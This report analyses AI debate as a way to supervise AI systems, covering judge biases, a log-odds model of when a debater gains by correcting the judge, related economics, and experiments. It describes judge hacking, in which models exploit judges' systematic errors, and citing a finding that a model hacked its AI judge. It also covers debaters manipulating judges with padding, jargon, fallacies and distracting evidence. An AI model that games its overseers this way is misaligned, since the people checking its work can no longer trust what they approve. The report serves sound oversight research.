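# Judge Biases in AI Debate: Which Ones an Opponent Has Reason to Correct

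## How debate is supposed to expose tricks, and three kinds of judge bias

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Researchers have since tried it with both people and language models as debaters and as judges.

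Developers train language models on human approval. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a right answer from one that merely looks right. Once they can't, the training rewards both, and a model can learn judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Systematic errors recur in the same direction, so collecting more judgments does not average them out. AI judges have the same weakness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) reports that a single model trained directly on a language-model judge's rewards learned to hack the judge in every setup the researchers tried. Debate could prevent this, at least on the tasks they studied.

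Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for finding the flaw. The judge then only has to recognise the flaw once that system has pointed it out, instead of spotting it unaided.

### The game and its central claim

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
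4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate, because the debaters were trained to give answers they would then have to defend.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the traveller initially prefers it. The Alaska agent then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali agent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent no longer expects another statement to change the traveller's mind. The traveller never gets a full list of beaches, prices and temperatures. The hope is that a strong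 opponent, free to attack any part of an answer, will choose the weakest, so that testing that part is enough to test the whole answer.

All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing only its own). They treat it as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

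The same reasoning applies to manipulation, since an agent can win by pointing out its opponent's attempt to manipulate the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, count "pointing out biases which might mislead the judge" among the legitimate moves in a debate.

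This hope has a mathematical version, which shows where judge bias can enter. In it, a fast algorithm H takes the place of the judge and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice wins if she can find a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y Bob could make. Each extra round adds another condition of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the class of problems a fast algorithm can decide alone.

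But the theorem lets the designer choose H to suit the problem, and a designer can't choose how human judges decide. Debaters try to win under whatever H they are given, so if H errs in a consistent direction, optimal play optimizes for the wrong function.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on debate, has run into the same difficulty. Its *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* has to assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges will actually face. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also from the institute, explains why random mistakes are less of a worry than systematic ones. Asking enough times overcomes random mistakes, but getting around a systematic mistake requires the procedure to find different questions to ask.

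### One question in three formats

The vacation game above uses free choice of sides. Each agent names the destination it expects to win with, so one may say Alaska and the other Bali, or both may say Bali. The mathematical version of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) also works this way, with the two debaters picking their answers simultaneously before they argue.

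When sides are assigned, the two agents must defend the answers they are given, one Alaska and the other Bali, however poor their chances. Irving and colleagues assigned sides in their own small experiment, making one agent honest and the other a liar. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where language models argued over comprehension questions about stories the judge had not read. The debaters got nearly identical instructions apart from the answer each had to defend, so the judge could learn nothing about whether an answer was right from the fact that a debater defended it.

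In consultancy, a single AI is assigned to argue for Bali with no opponent, and the traveller may question it. The consultant has no reason to bring up the passport, so the traveller has to think of it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) established consultancy as the baseline to compare debate against.

That last difference explains much of what debate achieves in practice. Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations to support it. So an opponent clearly helps by showing the judge suppressed facts. Whether it also helps when the judge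 has the facts but weighs them badly depends on how the judge goes wrong.

### Style, answer and role

A style bias is a tendency to reward some feature of presentation, such as length or jargon, regardless of which answer it supports. In a tournament run by Khan and colleagues, debaters wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, rated debaters more highly as the arguments got longer. People seem susceptible too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each judged one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used padding, needless jargon, fallacies or anchoring (leaning on information that the judge met early). Across all four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether that side was right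 or wrong. The estimate for padding alone was 11.1 points, but its uncertainty range just includes zero.

In these debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent neither padded its own case nor complained about the padding. The study therefore measures how much a trick helps when only one side uses it. Complaining might have helped the opponent. Participants who correctly identified the manipulating side sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But this is only a correlation, and people who already disbelieved a speech may have been readier to find fault with it.

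An answer bias is a tendency to favour a particular answer more than the evidence supports, regardless of who argues for it or how well. A traveller who already badly wants to go to Bali has this bias. Irving gives a more consequential example in an online comment. He observes that many organisations plan to have AI systems do safety research under this sort of supervision, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A judge deciding whether such a scheme works would very much want the answer to be yes.

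A role bias favours a debater because of their place in the procedure, such as first speaker or critic. Liu and colleagues found that participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But they used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each one, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing AI judges the same debate twice with the positions swapped. Swapping could change the judges' accuracy dramatically, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

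Some advantages of position, though, come from the rules of the debate rather than from the judge, so correcting the judge would not remove them. In the model that Kovařík and Carey analyse, the judge reasons flawlessly, but the second debater always has an edge, or at least never a disadvantage, because it can choose its evidence after seeing the opponent's.

### A doubtful judge is not necessarily a biased one

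Similar caution applies to answer bias. A judge's prior is the probability they give an answer before hearing the debate, and a lopsided prior may be sensible. The flawless judge in Kovařík and Carey's model begins with a prior that matches how often each state of the world occurs, and updates it correctly on whatever the debaters reveal. Such a judge might start out 99% sure of one answer and have no answer bias.

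Suppose one passport in twenty arrives late, so the traveller gives the Alaska agent's warning a 5% chance of being true. To raise that, the agent produces a notice from the passport office of a kind that is ten times as likely to appear when a passport is going to be late as when it isn't. The odds go from 1 to 19 up to 10 to 19, or about 34%. A traveller who moves to 34% and still books Bali may be making a reasonable bet. A traveller has an answer bias if they understand the notice but stay at 5%, or if they started at 0.1% only because they wanted to go to the beach.

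A judge's prior becomes an answer bias if it is unfounded or doesn't change with the evidence. An experimenter who knows the right answer can check how often a judge's initial doubts were justified. But debate is meant for cases where there is no known answer to check against, and there it can take a long time to tell a stubborn judge from a sensible one.

### Who gains by objecting

The simple argument for debate is that the game is zero-sum, so a trick that helps one debater hurts the other by the same amount, and the other debater has every reason to expose it. This section examines the claim that this reasoning weakens when a bias does not favor one debater over the other, and that the damage then depends on the kind of bias.

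Suppose a traveller is swayed by long arguments. Both agents can write them, so both do, and neither gains an advantage. Neither has much reason to point out the bias, because an agent that complains about padding invites the traveller to discount its own speeches too. But the bias may do no net harm, since the verdict can still depend on other differences between the two cases. This holds only if padding helps both agents equally. If padding hides the flaws in a bad argument more than it strengthens a good one, the agent with the bad argument gains an advantage.

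If the traveller is set on Bali and the agents can choose their sides freely, both may do best by saying Bali. They then compete to recommend Bali more persuasively. Neither has a reason to mention the passport, even though the harm may be great, because the passport counts against its own answer. An agent could switch to Alaska and raise the problem, but if the traveller won't listen, it loses. To an onlooker, the result looks like agreement between two independent advisers. Assigning sides would give the Alaska agent a reason to bring up the passport, but it wouldn't make the traveller willing to listen.

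Nobody seems to have published this distinction explicitly, but parts of it have appeared. Khan and colleagues come close to the point about style when they discuss AI judges' tendency to prefer text they wrote themselves. They call this "not an issue" in debates where the same model argues both sides, presumably because the preference then helps neither. They don't apply this reasoning to length, which they controlled with strict word limits. Irving and Askell come close to the point about answers. They suggest that debate could work well for a biased judge who is "willing to adjust once those biases are revealed", but could worsen the bias of a judge who is happy to have it reinforced. They don't say that both debaters might end up on the same side.

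Kovařík and Carey note that in a zero-sum debate, one debater will welcome a given shift in the judge's belief and the other will oppose it, unless both are indifferent. Their scoring rule rewards each debater for having an answer closer than its opponent's to the judge's final belief. Two debaters with identical answers therefore both score zero wherever the judge ends up, so neither has a reason to correct the judge.

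At Bowman's (2023) talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, which covered research with assigned sides, a listener asked whether the equilibrium of debate might be the one that exploits people's blind spots. Bowman agreed that the worry was real, but suspected that careful judges would eventually stop falling for a fallacy if someone repeatedly pointed it out. Assigning sides gives one debater a reason to do that, but there may be no such debater when debaters choose their own sides and the judge leans hard toward one answer.

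## When flagging a bias pays: a model with numbers

A debater who complains about a bias uses up part of a limited speech, so the complaint has to gain more than the debater loses by giving up that time. Whether it does depends on the size of the bias, which side benefits, and how far a complaint can shrink it. The small model below, made for this report, illustrates this with made-up round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

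### Adding up what moves a judge

The model uses log-odds because separate influences on a judge add on that scale. Odds are the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 77% means odds of 77 to 23, or about 3.3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here 1.2. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 23% has log-odds of −1.2. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−L)).

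For the traveller with the passport problem, the initial 5% chance of a late passport is −2.94 in log-odds. The notice from the passport office multiplied the odds by ten, which adds the logarithm of ten, 2.30, to the log-odds. The sum is −0.64, or about 34%, as before.

Now let one debater defend the true answer and the other a false one. The judge's log-odds for the true answer are

L = b + e + k(s1 − s2)

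Here b is the judge's answer bias, which is negative if the judge leans toward the false answer, and e is the evidence the true side has shown minus the evidence the false side has shown. The amounts of style the true and false sides use are s1 and s2, and k is the judge's sensitivity to style. The model leaves out role bias. Converting L into a probability gives the chance that the judge picks the true answer, which is 77% at L = 1.2.

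That last step assumes a judge whose verdicts vary. A judge who always chose the likelier answer would rule for the truth in all hundred debates, and a complaint would change the verdict only if it moved L across zero.

Liu and colleagues analysed their detective-story verdicts with a formula of the same shape. They took the log-odds that a participant sided with the first speaker, added a fixed amount if the first speaker used the trick and subtracted it if the second speaker did. If the two sides started level, the 8.6-point shift they found would equal about 0.35 in log-odds, so the 1.0 used below represents a strong style effect. Style and evidence are also hard to separate. The padded speeches in their study contained an extra supporting reason, and part of its effect arguably belongs in e. Their formula implies that the trick would cancel out if both sides used it, but they ran no debates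 where both did.

### Style on one side and on both

Start with an unbiased judge (b = 0) and evidence worth 1.2.

| Style used | L | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 77% |
| False side only, worth 1.0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| False side only, after a complaint halves k | 0.7 | 67% |
| Equal on both sides | 1.2 | 77% |
| Equal on both sides, evidence falls to 0.6 | 0.6 | 65% |

When only the false side pads its speeches, the truthful debater gains 12 points by pointing out the padding. The complaint adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the truthful debater's favor, so it helps as long as it displaces evidence worth less than 0.5.

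A liar can also gain by complaining about the bias. If only the honest debater pads, the honest debater wins 90% of the time, and a complaint that halves k cuts this to 85%. The liar gains five points, and the verdicts become less accurate because the bias was helping the honest side. If each side is equally likely to be the one padding, however, complaints improve accuracy on average, raising the honest debater's win rate from 72.5% to 75.7%.

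When both debaters pad their speeches equally, s1 − s2 is zero, so halving k has no effect and flagging the bias would only waste speaking time. The truthful debater also can't gain by dropping its padding alone, because that would give the false side a style advantage of 1.0 and lower the truthful debater's chance of winning back to 55%. Both therefore keep padding, and the judge reads longer speeches but reaches the same verdict as with two short ones.

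Padding is harmless here only if it does nothing but take up time. Suppose it also crowds out evidence, so that e falls to 0.6. Style still cancels exactly, but truth now wins 65% of the time instead of 77%. The truthful debater would like to undo that loss, but complaining alone won't do it, because a lower k does not bring back the missing evidence. If the debater only drops its own padding, e returns to 1.2, but the opponent's style again reduces truth's win rate to 55%. If the debater also complains about the opponent's padding, truth wins 67% of the time. That is only slightly better than 65%, and the gain would disappear if making the complaint reduced e by 0.1.

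### What cancellation needs

Style cancels out only if both debaters can use it equally. A strict word limit gives them the same room for padding but not the same supply of jargon. A case about visa rules, for example, offers more legal vocabulary than one about beaches. If the false side can use style worth 1.0 and the true side only 0.5, the true side wins 67% of the time and complaining about style becomes worthwhile again.

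The debaters also need equal skill. Irving and colleagues warn that if one agent is much stronger, it may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute. Their remedy is self-play, in which a single network plays both sides. That matches the debaters in general ability, though one network could still be better at making some kinds of claim sound convincing than others. Kovařík and Carey expect a stronger debater to win even when arguing the worse side of a question. They also expect a losing debater to complicate matters on purpose, since it has some chance of winning if the judge is confused.

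A third assumption is that padding helps both sides equally, since the formula uses a single k for both. But padding may help a false claim more than a true one. If the same amount of padding is worth 1.0 to the true side and 1.6 to the false side, L falls to 0.6 and the true side wins 65% of the time, even when both debaters pad with equal skill.

Kovařík and Carey construct an extreme case of this, which they call distracting evidence. A debater points to an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the judge's confidence in that answer drops to zero. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. In a harsher version, each problem takes one turn to raise and several to explain away, so the dishonest debater can continue until the judge runs out of patience and settles for a first impression.

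Finally, style has to add to the total without changing the other terms. The crowding-out example already violated this condition, and the effect is worse if the judge also has a mild answer bias. With b = −0.5 and e = 1.2, truth wins 67% of the time. If heavy padding on both sides tires the judge so much that e falls to 0.3, L drops to −0.2 and truth wins only 45% of the time. The padding still favours neither debater, but the answer bias now outweighs the evidence, so the false answer is the better one to defend.

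### When the judge leans toward the wrong answer

If we remove all style and set b = −2, with the evidence still at 1.2, then L is −0.8 and the true side wins 31% of the time, which is also the judge's accuracy when sides are assigned.

Under free choice the debaters will look at those odds before they pick an answer. If two debaters who give the same answer each win half the time, one debater's chances of winning are:

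| | Opponent gives the true answer | Opponent gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debater gives the true answer | 50% | 31% |
| Debater gives the false answer | 69% | 50% |

Giving the false answer is 19 points better for a debater whatever its opponent does. Both debaters therefore give it and split the wins, and the user receives the false answer every time. This doesn't require collusion, which Kovařík and Carey describe as a danger when rewards are not zero-sum. Here the rewards are zero-sum, and each debater is only maximizing its own reward.

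Once both debaters recommend Bali, b and e no longer affect the outcome, since they favour both speakers equally. How well each debater presents the case can still decide the winner. So a debater may have good reason to expose the other's padding but none to mention the passport. An observer who counted objections might conclude that the debate was working well, even if the passport never came up.

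Now suppose that argument can reduce the bias. The debater who switches to Alaska tells the traveller that the lure of the beach has skewed the decision, which moves b from −2 to −1. L becomes 0.2, so truth wins 55% of the time. That is better than the 50% the debater would get by agreeing on Bali, so the debater again gains by correcting the judge. The opponent's best response is then to switch as well. This one-unit correction changes the answer from always wrong to always right when debaters choose their sides, and raises the judge's accuracy from 31% to 55% when sides are assigned.

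In general, an opponent gains by switching to the truth and correcting the judge if b′ + e > 0, where b′ is the bias left after the best available correction. So the claim that no opponent gains by objecting holds only when the remaining bias outweighs the evidence.

Correcting a bias can gain little, because it leaves less room in the speech for evidence. If talking the traveller out of the bias used up 0.3 of the evidence, L would be −0.1, truth would win slightly less than half the time, and neither debater would try it. The opponent can also reply. Irving and colleagues expect that good debaters would learn to influence a judge's existing beliefs, which helps if such a bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurts otherwise. If the opponent talked the traveller halfway back to the original bias, to b = −1.5, truth would win 43% of the time.

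Which answer the debaters give also depends on whether they know which judge they will face. Suppose half of all judges have a bias of −2 and half have none. If the debaters can't tell the judges apart, one giving the true answer beats one giving the false answer 54% of the time on average, so both do best by telling every judge the truth. If they can recognise the biased judges, they will give each judge the answer that judge is more likely to accept.

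### Wanting to correct the judge and being able to

Assigning sides changes the incentive, because the Alaska debater can then win only if the traveller picks Alaska. Anything that raises L therefore helps that debater, however strong the bias, but the debater may be unable to correct the bias.

Under free choice, a debater's incentive to correct a bias depends on how much of it the debater can correct. It will defend the unpopular answer only if it expects to persuade the judge more than half the time. If it can correct the bias only partially, say from −2 to −1.5, it won't make even that partial correction.

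When sides are assigned, one debater has to raise the passport problem even if the traveller ignores it, so someone else can find it in the transcript later. If both debaters recommended Bali, the problem would not appear there.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) fixes each debater's side by forbidding it to concede or abandon the statement it has to defend. Debaters are also told to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning and reminded that winning is the main objective. Under these rules, a debater facing a hostile judge cannot switch to an easier answer.

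The incentive to flag a bias can still be weak when the bias is extreme. At b = −6, the truthful debater wins about 8 debates in a thousand, and a full unit of correction raises that to about 22. A system that learns from its wins and losses would get very few examples of the correction working.

### The case for free choice

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, and they defend this under the heading "No one is forced to lie". Unlike in a courtroom or a school debating contest, where somebody has to argue the weaker side, both agents in their game may argue for the truth, so nobody earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. They prefer this because designers don't know in advance what fooling a person amounts to, and because assigning a false answer would mean explicitly training a system to deceive. They did assign a liar in their own experiment, to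 test whether an honest agent could beat any liar. If it can, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent free to choose its answer should discover that.

Free choice also has the advantage of letting a debater answer that the question is too hard to settle, which fixed sides usually don't allow. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this answer if the debater successfully argues that its ignorance is justified.

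The model supports them when the judge is good enough. With b = 0 and e = 1.2, assigned sides yield the right answer 77% of the time. Under free choice, both debaters see that the true answer is more likely to win and both give it, so the user gets the right answer every time. Free choice magnifies the judge's final lean, so it works well when b + e is above zero and fails completely when it is below.

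Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument by the second agent could succeed if the first opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. They cite research on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than its logic. But their question concerns an opponent who tries to correct the judge and may fail. In the model, the opponent has a reason not to try, and the debate may never reveal how biased the judge was.

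Several of the proposed remedies, such as training judges or choosing better ones, would work by making b less negative. Another remedy, a majority vote of several judges, reduces accuracy when each judge is more likely to pick the false answer. If three independent judges each pick the truth 31% of the time, the majority picks it only 23% of the time.

### Putting a biased judge into Kovařík and Carey's model

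The additive form of the log-odds formula comes from Kovařík and Carey. In one version of their model, the debaters reveal facts that count as independent pieces of evidence. The judge starts with a prior, expressed in log-odds, and each relevant fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, while irrelevant facts change nothing. Two debaters arguing opposite sides each reveal the strongest facts for their own side, up to the number of turns they have.

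Answers in this model are probabilities, such as "77% likely". When both debaters play optimally, the judge's final log-odds equal the prior log-odds, plus the strongest evidence one debater can present, minus the strongest the other can. Kovařík and Carey prove that in the only equilibrium, both debaters predict that final belief and give it as their answer. The judge reasons correctly from each fact but doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which facts to present. The remaining error comes from the facts that neither debater had time to present, to the extent that those on one side outweigh those on the other.

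The paper suggests studying a judge with a biased prior in future work. Suppose the bias changes only the judge's starting point, not the weight of each fact. If the correct prior has log-odds of 0 and the facts presented add 1.2, both debaters answer 77% when the judge is unbiased. If the judge starts at −2 instead, the same facts bring the log-odds to −0.8, and both debaters answer 31%. The full bias of −2 carries over into the answer they agree on. The debaters can't talk the judge out of it, because the model only lets them reveal more facts.

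Revealing facts is sometimes enough to overcome a judge's bias. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, that debater can reveal them all, whatever the opponent does. The facts then determine the answer, so the judge's prior no longer matters, even if it is biased. In the terms used above, e is then large enough to outweigh any b.

If the debate is one turn too short, however, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey give the example of a claim that is true only if every condition on a list holds. The honest debater has to demonstrate each condition, while the dishonest one only has to avoid helping. They prove that the result can be this wrong in unfavourable cases with a flawless judge, and warn that such failures might become the norm with a biased one.

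They also suggest a test, which is to reverse the speaking order. If the debaters' rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But in the version with independent evidence, the order doesn't affect the final belief, even with a biased prior, so a judge who is two units off would pass the test.

### Competing advocates in economics

Economists have for decades studied the closely related question of whether competition between interested parties gives a decision-maker all the relevant facts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied parties who can present only verifiable information. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need the competition. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently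 opposed.

For full disclosure, debaters have to be opposed about what the decision-maker ends up believing, and a zero-sum game doesn't guarantee that. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate Milgrom and Roberts's condition for full disclosure as requiring that, whatever the true situation is, at least one party wants it known. Assigned sides meet this condition whenever one of the assigned answers is true, because the debater defending it wants the truth to come out. When both debaters have chosen Bali, they are still completely opposed about who should win, but neither wants the traveller to know about the passport.

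*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) gives the strongest reason not to worry much about biased judges. Its jury has its own prior beliefs and treats evidence as a random sample when the parties have in fact selected it. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. This condition is more plausible when debaters are assigned sides, as litigants are, than when they can choose whichever side the judge prefers. But litigants in the model also pay to produce evidence, so even a debater with an assigned side may not produce any if it sees little hope of winning.

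A judge can also learn from what a party fails to prove. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) shows that an impartial arbitrator does strictly better by hearing two opposing parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well, which lets the arbitrator learn from contests that look inconclusive. For instance, if the Alaska agent could easily have produced the passport notice and didn't, its silence counts against the warning. Shin's result assumes the arbitrator is impartial, and one with an answer bias might put the burden on the wrong party.

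Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) comes closest to the idea that exaggeration cancels out. In their model, an adversarial court bases its verdict on the difference between the most favourable evidence each party produces, while an inquisitor uses the average of a sample. They find that neither method is always better.

Relying on the extremes can mislead a judge even when both debaters are equally selective. Suppose five visitors rate a hotel in Bali 1, 6, 6, 7 and 7, an average of 5.4. One debater quotes the best rating and the other quotes the worst, so a traveller who averages the two gets 4. That estimate is too low because the worst rating is much further from the average than the best one is.

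Free choice of sides has a close counterpart in elections, where two candidates choose positions and voters pick between them. In *Hiding Information in Electoral Competition*, Lagerlöf and Heidhues (2002) gave each candidate some private information about which policy would be best. They found that candidates had a strong incentive to bias their positions toward what voters already believed. The information was harder to convey when the voters' prior was stronger, and when the two candidates' information was less alike. Two copies of one AI model probably have much the same information, which should reduce the second difficulty but not the first.

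A candidate who cares about good policy as well as winning may resist pandering to voters. In the model of *polarization and pandering in common interest elections*, candidates move closer together the more they care about winning. If they care enough, they adopt identical positions, which can lead to a policy that everyone knows is undesirable. Debaters in the original game care only about winning.

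But candidates do not always pander. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024), in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, find that candidates may instead exaggerate their private information when they can choose any position along a line. Each candidate has seen only one signal and so relies heavily on the prior. A rational voter who can infer both signals from the two positions relies on the prior less, and would prefer whichever candidate had moved further from it. This gives candidates a reason to move further still. They cannot do this when there are only two possible policies, and the log-odds model above has only two answers. A question with many possible answers might therefore give debaters a reason to move away from the judge's prior. However, this result assumes a voter who reasons correctly, and Kartik and colleagues report later work finding that voters' confirmation bias can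 weaken the effect.

Their main result is discouraging in another way. Under fairly general conditions, voters do no better than they would by making good use of one candidate's information. A candidate who cares only about winning must be equally likely to win with any position they ever take, even after learning the rival's, since otherwise they would switch to the better one. Voters therefore gain nothing on average by choosing between the candidates instead of always electing the same one. In these elections, however, candidates can communicate only through their positions, whereas a debater can also produce the notice from the passport office, which the traveller can check.

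## Experiments on judges who already favour an answer

How far an argument can move a real judge depends on how firmly the judge holds a belief. The model above uses assumed values for this firmness. Psychologists measured something similar decades before anyone proposed AI debate.

### Believable conclusions

Researchers often study belief bias, the tendency to judge arguments by prior belief, using syllogisms, which are short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. "All warm places are pleasant; Bali is pleasant; so Bali is warm" has a believable conclusion, but it is invalid because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which allow Bali to be pleasant without being warm. "All warm places are in Europe; Bali is warm; so Bali is in Europe" is valid because the conclusion does follow, even though it is absurd. Someone judging only whether the conclusion follows should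 reject the first and accept the second.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran three experiments with arguments like these. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), a blog post about the research, gives the share of people who accepted each kind:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% |
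| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% |

When people found the conclusion believable, they accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often. When they didn't, they were almost six times as likely to accept a valid argument as an invalid one, but they still rejected more than half of the valid ones.

This doesn't fit the additive formula from the previous section, under which validity would shift the log-odds by the same amount in both rows. Validity adds about 2.3 for unbelievable conclusions and nothing for believable ones. People seem to accept an argument without checking it unless they doubt its conclusion. Evans and colleagues consistently found this interaction, along with a substantial overall effect of logic.

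A sound argument for an answer the judge doesn't favour therefore has some chance of succeeding by itself. But the judge will probably miss a flaw in an argument for the answer they do favour unless the opponent points it out. Nobody pointed out flaws to the judges in these experiments, so the results show how badly judges do without that help.

Pointing out the flaw may not work either. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Irving and colleagues note that the honest agent's reply may rest on premises that both agents accept but the judge doesn't. Both vacation agents know that Bali requires a passport. If the traveller is sure it doesn't, a warning that their passport will arrive late won't persuade them, and the Bali agent has no reason to correct the mistake.

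They also cite signs that belief bias varies with the person and the situation. Cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how strongly people showed the bias, and people who could think of alternative versions of the premises showed less of it. Strong negative emotions also reduced it. Two studies found that time pressure affected the bias, and a third did not.

### A digit the honest side could not disprove

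The first debate judge that Irving and colleagues tested was a small image classifier, which rhetoric could not sway. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, drawn in white on black, that was hidden from the judge. One debater claimed the true digit and the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, up to six in total, and the judge chose whichever claimed digit fitted those pixels better. The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from six randomly chosen lit pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time.

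When the debaters chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. This was a demanding test because the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine false digits would have won. With only four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Requiring the liar to name a digit in advance affected the judge's accuracy. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar instead, six-pixel accuracy was 74.4%. Moving second also helped, as it does in Kovařík and Carey's model.

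The lies that still worked in the debates were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels had been scattered fairly widely. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Most of a 5 lies inside the outline of an 8, so the lit pixels of a 5 tend to fit both claims. The two digits differ where the 8 has a stroke and the 5 is blank, but the rules allowed the debaters to reveal only lit pixels. Irving and colleagues think this rule probably explains the pattern, though they report no games without it.

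Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Both debaters used a search program that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The honest debater had a strong incentive to correct the judge and could predict its responses, but no legal move would have corrected it. In the model's terms, the rules capped e. A more open-minded judge would not have helped much, because a fair reader might also have taken those six pixels for an 8.

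Irving and colleagues also played an informal game with people that gave the debaters more freedom than the digit game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it. They may say anything, and each may reveal one pixel. In the paper's example, the honest player points to the cat's green eye, and the liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would show more green above or below that spot. The digit game didn't allow this kind of argument, which relies on something being missing. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they published no figures.

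### People who start out wrong

Irving and colleagues also wondered whether debate could correct people's mistaken moral sentiments, and suggested testing this on a subject where people are prone to bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, reports a similar test with factual beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes.

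Participants first chose between two general claims, for instance that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs. Each participant then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After either reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn, and did not know what the participant believed.

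In one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that it funded research into such flights and then concluded they weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other debater replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

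The study collected 507 responses across five experiments, but its main result rests on the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no gain. An average like that could hide a group of mistaken judges who never budged, so the results by starting belief matter more:

| Procedure | General belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
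|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate | Mistaken | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy | Mistaken | 32 | 38% | 34% |

Of the 45 people with a mistaken general belief who read a debate, 36 first chose the false specific statement. Thirteen of them switched to the true one, and two people switched the other way. Taken alone, a split of 13 to 2 would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. But Carro and colleagues ran many tests, and after they corrected for this, the result was not significant (p = .163). The mistaken judges probably did shift toward the true statement, but 23 of the 36 kept the wrong answer.

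The mistaken general belief doesn't seem to have kept those people from switching. Eighteen others had the correct general belief and still chose the false specific statement at first. Six of them switched, almost the same proportion, though the numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

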